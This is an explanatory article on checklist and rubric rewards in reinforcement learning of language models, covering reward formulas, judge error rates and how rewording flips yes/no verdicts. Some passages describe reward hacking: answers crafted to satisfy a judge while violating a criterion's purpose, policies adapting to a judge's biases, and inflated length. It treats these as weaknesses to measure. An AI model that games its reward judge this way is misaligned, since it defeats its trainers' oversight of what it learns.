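# Binary checklist and rubric rewards in policy-gradient training: how rewording changes verdicts and what the optimiser does with them

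## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by having a second model grade each of its answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric or checklist. The sum of the grades is the reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. The grading model is called the judge, or in some papers the verifier. Its yes or no on one criterion is a verdict, scored 1 for met and 0 for not met.

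Rubric rewards extend a method that already worked in mathematics and programming, where a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. A patient's question about symptoms has no such answer key. A good reply must be correct, complete, safe and clear, and two good replies may have almost no wording in common. One common substitute is a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need a large supply of comparisons. A simpler substitute is to ask a judge for one overall mark from 1 to 10, which a rubric splits into parts that a person can read and dispute.

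### From verdicts to a reward

Rubrics are usually specific to one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write them from reference answers for about 20,000 medical questions, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric awards 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and 2 for interpreting the patient's base deficit.

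A smaller, invented example illustrates the arithmetic. It resembles a sample training rubric on chest pain in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026). A user writes that their father has had chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what to do. The rubric has four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Responses A and B give the same advice in different words. For the third criterion, A has "have him sit down and rest until the ambulance comes", and B has "keep him seated and still until the ambulance comes". The judge marks the criterion as met for A but not for B.

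| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Names symptoms that point to a heart attack | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises rest while waiting for help | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests noting when the pain began | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard reward is the weighted share of criteria met. With weights w and verdicts v for the k criteria of a rubric,

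$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Response A earns 10/10 = 1.0 and response B earns 8/10 = 0.8. A flip is a change of verdict between two versions with the same meaning, and this one lowers the reward by a fifth of its full value. Gunjal and colleagues note that rewarding a checkable answer in mathematics is a special case of the formula, with a single criterion of weight 1.

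Many rubrics also list faults, and here the conventions diverge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give faults a negative weight and credit a response for avoiding them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j v_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-v_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses a different rule. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives it as pseudocode. The rule adds the points for every criterion met, including negative points, divides the total by the sum of the positive points alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the chest-pain rubric gains a fifth item, "recommends another person's prescription medicine", with weight −2. A response that meets all four positive criteria but also makes this recommendation scores 10/12, or 0.83,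 under the first rule and 8/10 under HealthBench's. An empty response scores 0.17 under the first rule, because it does not make the recommendation, and 0 under HealthBench's. Clipping also removes differences between the lowest scores. A response that makes the recommendation and meets only the criterion of weight 1 scores −0.1 before clipping and 0 after, the same as an empty response.

Gunjal and colleagues use no negative weights in training. They phrase each fault as something to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation") and give it a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight, which is easy to get wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues' sample rubric gives "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" a weight of −2, so a judge that took the sentence literally would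 deduct two points from an answer that avoided such instructions.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

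In the set-up of Gunjal and colleagues, a step begins with the policy, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, writing 16 responses to one prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, then checks each response against the prompt's rubric. At 7.5 criteria per rubric that makes about 120 verdicts for a single prompt. The weighted sum turns them into 16 rewards, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage that response:

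$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of responses in the group. Suppose four responses to the chest-pain question earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A reward of 0.7 counts in favour of a response in this group, but would count against the same response in a group with an average of 0.8. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than other methods need because each advantage depends on the other responses in the group. The number of responses per prompt in published rubric runs ranges at least from 8 to 32.

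The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. For each token GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. The clip removes the incentive to move further once the ratio has changed by ε, often 0.2. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though some rubric runs leave it out.

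The checklist verdicts are combined into a single number before GRPO computes the advantage, and all tokens in a response share that advantage. The sentence about the ambulance and the sentence about resting are therefore reinforced or discouraged equally, whichever of them earned or lost the points. The policy learns which features go with higher reward only over many groups.

### Separate verdicts or one overall mark

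Gunjal and colleagues call the procedure described so far explicit aggregation, in which the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainers rescale to between 0 and 1. No formula then links any single criterion to the reward. Response B might get the same 9 as response A, or it might get an 8, and nobody could trace the difference to the advice about rest.

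Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, but criteria in a sum compensate for one another, a weakness central to the analysis in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). A reply that never mentions an ambulance can still collect 0.6 from the other three chest-pain criteria. Covering one more item also always adds to the score, and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, reports a possible consequence. After 200 training steps, explicit aggregation scored 56.19 on the hard part of HealthBench, against 50.50 for implicit. However, its answers had grown to about twice the length, and after adjustment for length it scored 3.82, against 31.94 for implicit. The report tentatively suggests that an overall mark stops rising when further items no longer affect the judge's assessment, while a sum rises with each one.

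A second choice is whether to give partial credit. The weighted sum gives some reward for every criterion met. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so response A keeps its 1 and response B drops to 0 because of the same refused sentence. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) defend partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* because it ranks imperfect answers. Four yes/no criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 can produce eleven different rewards under the weighted sum but only two under all-or-nothing scoring, which may give a whole group zero early in training.

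Some evidence favours all-or-nothing rewards over partial credit. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, compared three rewards on its own benchmark. Training with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. Benchmarks of that kind count a response as successful only when it satisfies every instruction, so the all-or-nothing reward had the advantage of matching the test. The result does not show whether that reward would help with medical advice, where a reply can be useful and still miss an item.

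### The work that made the method popular

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared training on rubrics with training on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. Its best rubric variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, training on the overall mark alone gave 23.9%, training on a comparison with a reference answer gave 31.7%, and training on rubrics that a model had written using reference answers gave 35.9%. The model-written rubrics did no worse than rubrics written by human experts, which gave 34.8%.

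These results are limited evidence about yes/no checklists for two reasons. The best variant was the implicit one, in which the judge never issues separate verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had adapted to its scoring tendencies would have benefited in the evaluation too. The multiple-choice gain is smaller, but this second problem affects it much less. The exact weights seem to have mattered little, since the score was 38.8% without the category labels that carry the weighting and 37.2% with the full rubric.

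The other influential paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared the same month. The researchers built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. They collected responses of varying quality to each instruction, then had a model list the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded the responses, with help from small programs for items such as "contains the word X". The resulting 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks in the study, which no rival source of feedback achieved. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. However, a conventional reward model did clearly better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

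The paper's method differs from the training step above in two ways, although it is often cited as support for checklist rewards in general. First, the items are yes/no questions, but the judge answered each with a number from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such answers. Second, they trained with direct preference optimization, using pairs of responses in which they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They left policy-gradient methods like GRPO to future work.

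One of their examples bears directly on rewording. A model was asked for a sentence with the word "dense" and produced two acceptable sentences about a forest. A leading reward model scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. This is encouraging for checklists, but it comes from a handful of chosen cases, and the scores are averages rather than single yes-or-no verdicts.

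Rubrics have since spread beyond these experiments. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often describe the practice only in part.

### When the verdict is wrong

Responses A and B give the same advice, so at least one of the two verdicts on the third criterion must be wrong. If the advice meets the criterion, the verdict on B is a false negative, meaning that the criterion was met but not credited. If "rest" was meant more strictly, such as lying down, the verdict on A is a false positive, meaning that the criterion was credited but not met. In either case, A receives a reward of 1.0 and B receives 0.8.

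Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges wrongly credited or wrongly refused a criterion, using the majority vote of three frontier models as the reference. That panel agrees with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly refused 3.2%. Another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly refused almost none. At GPT-4o-mini's combined error rate, about 20 of the 120 verdicts on one prompt's group of responses would be wrong.

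The direction and pattern of the errors also matter. Viswanathan and colleagues designed their checklists around an earlier observation that false positives often do more damage in reinforcement learning than false negatives. Bhattarai and colleagues show that independent errors on separate criteria partly average out in the weighted sum, whereas systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, do not.

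## How often verdicts change when the meaning does not

In the chest-pain example, the judge credited response A's advice about rest but not response B's. The wording may have caused the difference, or the judge may give different verdicts on the same sentence from run to run. One pair of verdicts can't show which, so researchers change one part of the judge's input at a time.

| What changes | Example |
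|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge checks response B twice against the same criterion |
| The judge's instructions | "Does the response meet this criterion?" becomes "Is this criterion satisfied?" |
| The criterion | "Advises rest while waiting for help" becomes "Tells the patient to rest until help arrives" |
| The response | "sit down and rest" becomes "seated and still" |

In a typical training run, the instructions and criteria stay the same while the policy keeps wording its answers in new ways. The effect of rewording a response therefore matters most for training, but it has the least direct evidence. Tests that reword instructions or criteria help indirectly by showing how many verdicts are so close to the border between yes and no that an irrelevant change can flip them.

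### Repeated judging as the baseline

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so a judge can give different verdicts on identical text. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model pick the most likely word each time. This reduces contradictions but does not always remove them. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran 24 of their 25 judges at temperature zero. Across 98 combinations of judge and task, the share of identical prompts that received the same answer twice still ranged from 63% to 100%.

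Rewording can only account for disagreement beyond the level that occurs when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 95% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 88% when it is reworded. Rewording then accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 5 would have occurred anyway.

For yes/no verdicts the subtraction has an exact meaning. Let p be the probability of a yes under one wording of the prompt, and q the probability under another. Two verdicts under the same wording agree with probability p² + (1−p)² or q² + (1−q)². Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). Subtracting this from the average of the two repeat agreements leaves

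$$\text{loss of agreement} = (p-q)^2$$

which is the yes/no case of a formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give for any number of possible answers. If a new wording turns a certain yes into a certain no, the loss is 1. If it moves the probability of a yes from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss is only 0.04, although the average verdict has fallen by 0.2. A reward computed from the verdicts falls with the average verdict, so a small loss of agreement can go with a noticeably larger change in reward.

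The square also means that noise can hide sensitivity to wording. When rating the coherence of summaries, the small model Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time it saw an identical prompt, but on only 66.8% of items after rewording. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the same rating on 74.2% of identical prompts and 72.0% of reworded ones. Agreement fell by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 2.2 for DeepSeek, but the smaller drop is poor evidence of stability because DeepSeek's agreement was already low on identical prompts, which left less room for it to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

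The baseline also depends on how the judge is run. The same researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls and then through an agent harness, a software layer that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not expose the temperature setting. On factual questions, repeat agreement fell from 100% to 91%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The effect shrank because noisier answers masked more of it, not because the model had become less sensitive to wording. A team therefore needs to measure its training judge's baseline with the same prompts, batching and settings that it uses in training.

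When the same text gets different verdicts on repeated judging, the disagreement is random error for training purposes, because the text contains no feature that a policy could learn to produce for a better verdict.

### The same text judged twice

The lowest figures for yes/no criteria come from software engineering. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model explore a code repository and write a checklist for a proposed fix. GPT-5 then marked each item as satisfied or not, without running the code. To test repeatability, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each item five times in a sample of 100 written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. They called an item flaky if the five verdicts were not unanimous, which was the case for 2% of Sonnet's items and 9% of Qwen's.

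Disagreement is more likely to appear among five judgings of an item than between two, so these percentages overstate how often two judgings would differ. A four-to-one split produces disagreement in 4 of the 10 possible pairs of verdicts, and a three-to-two split in 6. The 9% therefore means that two judgings would differ on about 4% to 5% of items, and the 2% means they would differ on about 1%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the low rates to their requirement that each item be self-contained and test one thing. The gap between the two rubric writers supports the idea that the text of a criterion affects repeatability, but the result is tentative because there were only 100 items on each side.

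Medical criteria produce more disagreement. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and had the open model Qwen3.8-27B judge the same 997 criteria three times at a temperature of 0.7. Any two runs differed on between 6.4% and 7.7% of the verdicts. Software criteria can be as specific as whether a patch changes a named class in a named file, but medical criteria often concern whether an explanation is adequate or a warning clear enough, and people disagree about those questions too. Two physicians who independently judged the same response agreed on only 75.6% of the criteria they shared. The studies also used different judges and settings, so the subject matter may explain only part of the higher disagreement.

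Judging is even less repeatable when the judge chooses between two responses under a broad rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics meant for reuse across many prompts, with criteria such as factual support or instruction following. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on 500 pairs of responses, again at a temperature of 0.7, and counted the pairs on which at least one run picked a different winner from the majority. The share ranged from 13.9% to 37.8%, depending on which method had produced the rubric. By the same conversion as above, two runs would differ on between 6% and 23% of pairs. The share also varied with the data. With rubrics from the researchers' own method, it was 10.9% on one collection of conversations and 41.2% on a collection of expert-level prompts.

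### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense*, the largest of these tests, has 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets, divided among four tasks. In the task closest to a checklist item, the judge says yes or no to whether a statement is factually correct. In the others it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. Each item comes with two versions of the instructions. In the factual task, for example, the judge might see "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. The statement is worded identically in both, and both require a one-word answer.

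On the factual questions, rewording cost an average of 5.7 percentage points of agreement beyond the repeat baseline. Individual judges differed widely:

| Judge, factual yes/no questions | Same prompt twice | Two wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 1.6 points |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6% | 95.2% | 4.4 points |
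| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 11.4 points |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | 14.0 points |

An average loss of 0.057 could mean anything from 5.7% of verdicts reversing completely, with the rest unchanged, to the probability of a yes moving by about 24 percentage points on every item. Most of these judges almost always repeated their own answers, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. If rubric criteria behaved like these factual statements, rewording the judge's instructions would change about 7 of the 120 verdicts in the training step described earlier. That is fewer than the roughly 20 wrong verdicts implied by GPT-4o-mini's error rate, and many of the 7 would probably be among the doubtful cases.

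The loss was smaller when judges chose between two responses (4.5 points) or two passages (3.4 points), and much larger when they rated coherence on a five-point scale (18.1 points). Having five possible answers gives a judge's verdicts more ways to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two classes, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the original scale were by a single point.

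The researchers had decided to treat losses under 2 points as unimportant in practice. They also counted seven judges from one company as weaker evidence than seven independent judges, because models from one company share training data and methods. On this stricter test, losses on the factual and coherence tasks were clearly above 2 points, but the evidence for the two comparison tasks was inconclusive. Larger models were not reliably steadier. On factual questions, the loss was 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4.2 for the 14-billion one and 4.4 for the 32-billion one.

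The main weakness of this measurement is that it assumes the paired instructions mean the same thing. Software checked that the instructions in each pair requested the same set of answers and that neither negated the other, but no independent person or model confirmed that the 40 pairs were equivalent. A judge could reasonably apply a slightly different standard to "accurate" than to "factually correct". The judges also include no OpenAI models, although these are commonly used as judges in rubric training.

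Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a related experiment by Yagubyan, who repeated each evaluation fifty times and compared the majority verdicts under equivalent instructions. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases, although the experiment covered only two judges from one provider. A majority over fifty runs removes nearly all of the random disagreement, so the remaining differences come from the wording. Repeating a judgment gives a more precise estimate of a judge's verdict under one prompt, but it does not remove the effect of that prompt's wording.

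### Rewording the criterion

Rewording a criterion is like rewording the instructions, but a criterion is usually more specific, so it is harder to rephrase without changing its meaning. The three relevant studies measure different things, and only one counts changes in yes/no verdicts.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested three versions of each rubric: the original, one with the order reversed, and one reworded. In their example of rewording, "crystal clear and completely logical" becomes "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". GPT-4o-mini used the versions to score student essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and short texts generated from data. Results tended to shift more between versions with methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than with the researchers' own system, RULERS, which converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist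 and then adjusts the scores to match human ones. The differences between methods were smaller on the generated texts, where the rubric was short and simple.

Hong and colleagues measured how well each set of scores agreed with human scores. This measure can miss changes in individual verdicts. If a new wording makes the judge too strict on ten essays and stops it being too strict on ten others, agreement may stay the same even though twenty scores have changed.

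In *PReMISE*, Roy and colleagues generated five paraphrases of every criterion and had the judge, DeepSeek-V3, score the same 500 pairs of responses under each. They calculated the rank correlation between the results, which is 1 if two versions order the cases identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across methods of producing rubrics, which is low for criteria that are meant to be equivalent.

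The correlations do not isolate the effect of wording, because random variation in the judge's scores also lowers them, and Roy and colleagues did not subtract it. Rubrics from a method called Auto-Rubric had the lowest share of changed winners in repeated judging, at 13.9%, but also the lowest correlation between paraphrases. Their criteria may be steady under repetition but sensitive to wording. Another possibility is that the criteria rarely apply. On one dataset they were relevant to about 3% of prompts on average, and a judge may score criteria consistently simply because they are irrelevant, while small differences in the remaining scores change the order.

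*JHealthBench-L* provides the most direct evidence on yes/no criteria. Hisada and colleagues used two Japanese versions of the HealthBench rubrics, a plain machine translation and a version that a language model and physicians had adapted to Japanese health care. For the 44 conversations that were identical in both, they graded the same responses from 18 models with each version of the rubrics and compared the verdicts.

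| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New translation without a substantive edit | 10.7% |
| General edits and rewrites by physicians | 17.8% to 19.1% |
| Adaptation to Japanese care | 25.5% |
| Changes made during the final reviews | 28.3% |
| All modified criteria together | 17.7% |

Many of the edits behind the 17.7% changed what a response had to contain. A good judge should change its verdict in such cases, so the figure does not measure sensitivity to wording. In one chest-pain conversation, the machine-translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 responses met it. The adapted criterion required Japan's number, 119, and 48 of the 54 met it.

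The new translations come much closer to changing only the wording. Their rate is 3.4 points above the 7.3% for unchanged criteria, a difference of the same order as the losses in *JudgeSense*. This difference is approximate because the two rates come from different criteria. Criteria that two rounds of translation left unchanged are probably short and simple, and the judge may apply them more consistently. If so, the true baseline for the retranslated criteria would be higher than 7.3% and the effect of wording smaller than 3.4 points. Small shifts in meaning between the translations would also make the wording effect look larger than it is.

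In the same study, the share of criteria that responses met changed by only 0.8 percentage points when the edits were purely stylistic. Hisada and colleagues conclude that stylistic edits do not affect grading, but the figure shows only that the judge was about as strict on average. Verdicts that changed from yes to no may have balanced those that changed from no to yes. That would matter little for ranking models by their average score, and the ranking of the 18 models was largely the same under both rubrics. In training, however, each response receives its own reward, so a point gained by one response does not make up for a point lost by another.

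### Verdicts that should change and do not

A judge that returns yes for every item never changes its verdict when the wording changes, so a test of rewording alone might make a very lenient judge, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, look dependable. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues also report agreement corrected for chance and measure accuracy separately.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this failure by reversing rating scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, while keeping the descriptions of quality the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should change a 5 into a 1. They converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6) and calculated the share that matched the originals. They then subtracted this share from the judge's agreement with itself across two runs of the normal rubric.

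Reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the same rating to 90.1% of summaries when it rated them twice in the normal way, but to only 65.2% after reversal. The largest drop, 33.3 percentage points, was for Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 had no measurable drop on a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers. Larger models were not reliably more consistent here either. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger drops than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

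The comparison of Gemma-4-31B with GPT-5.4 on summaries shows why the repeat baseline is necessary. Under the normal rubric, repeat scores matched the originals on 97.7% of items for Gemma and 86.2% for GPT-5.4. After reversal, the figures were 80.8% and 81.9%, so without the baseline the two models would look about equally robust. Reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma but only 4.2 for GPT-5.4, because most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was ordinary noise.

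The test uses scales on which 1 is the best mark, which people very rarely write, and it does not involve yes/no answers. The nearest equivalent in a checklist is a criterion that describes a fault. If a criterion with a negative weight reads "fails to advise calling an ambulance", the correct verdict on a good response is "not met". A judge that instead assesses whether the response is good will answer "met" and cause a deduction. The HealthBench grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues translated for their judge, includes a warning against this mistake and two worked examples.

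The rubrics themselves can contain the same confusion. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for the good advice of telling a user what to do as the ambulance arrives. They also found criteria that were negatives of each other, such as a reward for recommending medical care and a penalty for failing to recommend it. Such pairs provide a simple way to check a judge, because marking both criteria as met or both as not met is a contradiction.

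Reversed questions can also make a stability test inaccurate. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, one set of factual instructions swapped the meanings of yes and no. A judge that correctly applied the swap changed its answer, and the benchmark counted this as inconsistency. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the dataset.

### Rewording the response

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which give a whole response one score and use no checklist. It took a standard benchmark of better and worse responses and altered the texts, by paraphrase and in other ways that should not affect which response is better. The leading models' accuracy fell substantially, in some cases to well below random guessing.

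The same researchers tried to fix this by adding a term to reward-model training that pushed the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The model also became more robust to other kinds of alteration, and its drop in accuracy on a difficult set of conversations was about half as large. A language model aligned with this reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against one aligned with an ordinary reward model. This suggests that sensitivity to wording had been lowering the quality of the trained model, although even 59% is a modest improvement over the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

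Roy and colleagues also tested rubric judges by varying the response, but they used new responses rather than reworded ones. A language model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An answer counted as a successful attack if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed the violation. Between 30% and 52% of attacks succeeded, depending on the source of the rubric. These percentages are approximate because human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the separate model reported in a validation sample.

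Agreement among judges was a poor guide to how often attacks succeeded. Rubrics from two methods, AgentEval and Inverse CAI, produced almost the same agreement among three judges (0.58 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect), but attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the AgentEval rubrics and 52% against the Inverse CAI rubrics. Several judges can share the same weakness, and a single judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

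No published study appears to have reworded responses without changing their content and then counted how often verdicts on single yes/no criteria flipped in a reward used for training. How often a policy can gain or lose a checklist point through wording alone is therefore unknown. Evidence from rewording instructions and criteria suggests that a few percent of verdicts might change beyond the repeat baseline, with large differences between judges, but nobody has shown that the same is true of rewording responses. A response is usually much longer than a criterion, so it has many more places where wording could influence the judge.

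The experiment would follow the design of *JudgeSense*. It would judge the original response twice and the rewritten response twice against the same criterion, then subtract the disagreement between repeated judgements from the disagreement between the two versions. Preparing the texts would take more work than in *JudgeSense*, where each pair of instructions serves many items and a person can check all 40 pairs by hand. Here, each rewritten response would need to be checked against every criterion in its rubric. Even replacing "sit down and rest" with "seated and still" could change the meaning for a doctor who wants the patient lying down, and a change of verdict for that reason would be correct.

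## Why a yes/no cut turns small shifts into large reward changes

How much a rewording changes the reward depends on how close the response was to the border between yes and no. As a simple model, suppose the judge has an inner score for how well a response meets each criterion, and the verdict is 1 when that score passes a threshold. "Sit down and rest" might score just above the threshold for advising rest, and "seated and still" just below it. Only the first response would earn the points, even though the scores would be nearly equal.

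The inner score is partly observable in the judge's next-word probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of words that mean yes by the total for yes and no, and describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of the result. At temperature zero the judge writes the more likely word, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, also treats a verdict as the result of comparing a score on an unreported scale with one cutoff.

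### The chance of a flip

Let rewording add a random error to the inner score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the response sits d units of s above the threshold, a random rewording passes with probability p = Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent rewordings get different verdicts if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse:

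$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

| Distance from the threshold | Chance that a rewording passes | Chance that two rewordings differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 s above | 84% | 27% |
| 2 s above | 98% | 4% |
| 3 s above | 99.9% | 0.3% |

A response below the threshold has the same chance of a flip as one equally far above it.

Suppose the inner score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If two wordings give a response scores of 0.48 and 0.52, the scores differ by 0.04 but the verdicts differ by 1, which is 25 times as much. If the scores are 0.78 and 0.82, the verdicts are the same, so the cut removes the difference. When scores are spread evenly over the scale, a shift of 0.04 moves 4% of responses across the threshold, and the average change in the verdict is also 0.04. Because the cut concentrates this change in a few responses, the average squared change,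 which matters for the variance of the reward, rises from 0.0016 to 0.04.

Small errors can produce flip rates like those in the rewording experiments. If scores are spread evenly and s is a twentieth of the scale, two rewordings would give different verdicts on about 5.6% of responses. Nearly three quarters of those flips would fall within one s of the threshold, a band that holds only a tenth of all responses.

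### Borderline criteria separate the responses

A criterion helps to rank a group of responses only if some meet it and others do not. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict on every response in a group, depending on the dataset and the policy. In a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every response's reward, and that amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. All differences in reward therefore come from the other criteria. On each of these, the responses' scores lie on both sides of the threshold, so some are likely to be close to it.

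The same researchers had GPT-5.5 judge identical material three times. Two runs differed on about 5% of verdicts overall, but on 11% for criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses met. In a larger sample, the overall rate was about half as high. These differences came from repetition, not rewording, but they were concentrated where the threshold model predicts. This small share of changed verdicts had a much larger effect on the reward. Among pairs of responses with different weighted sums, only 71% on average kept their order when the judge graded them again, ranging from 78% on medical prompts to 64% on one set of science prompts.

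Flips are similarly concentrated when a judge compares two responses. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ten times at temperature zero on the benchmark Arena-Hard. The flip rate was 4.9% overall and about 40% on items where the verdict changed at least once. Part of that gap is automatic, because the second figure excludes every stable item. The ranking of ten candidate models barely changed between runs because the noise averaged out over 500 prompts, but a training reward averages only over the criteria of one rubric.

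The most demanding test of the model gave a mixed result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) asked four small LLM judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe under a written policy. The study first replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which amounts to moving the threshold. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe. A shifted threshold should produce this pattern because it can change verdicts in only one direction.

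They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept its meaning. If small random errors caused the resulting flips, clear cases should rarely have flipped. In one of the two datasets, half the sampled cases were clear and half were ambiguous. For three of the judges, rewriting flipped 3.2% to 3.6% of verdicts on that sample beyond the repeat baseline, and 2.7% to 3.7% on the clear cases alone.

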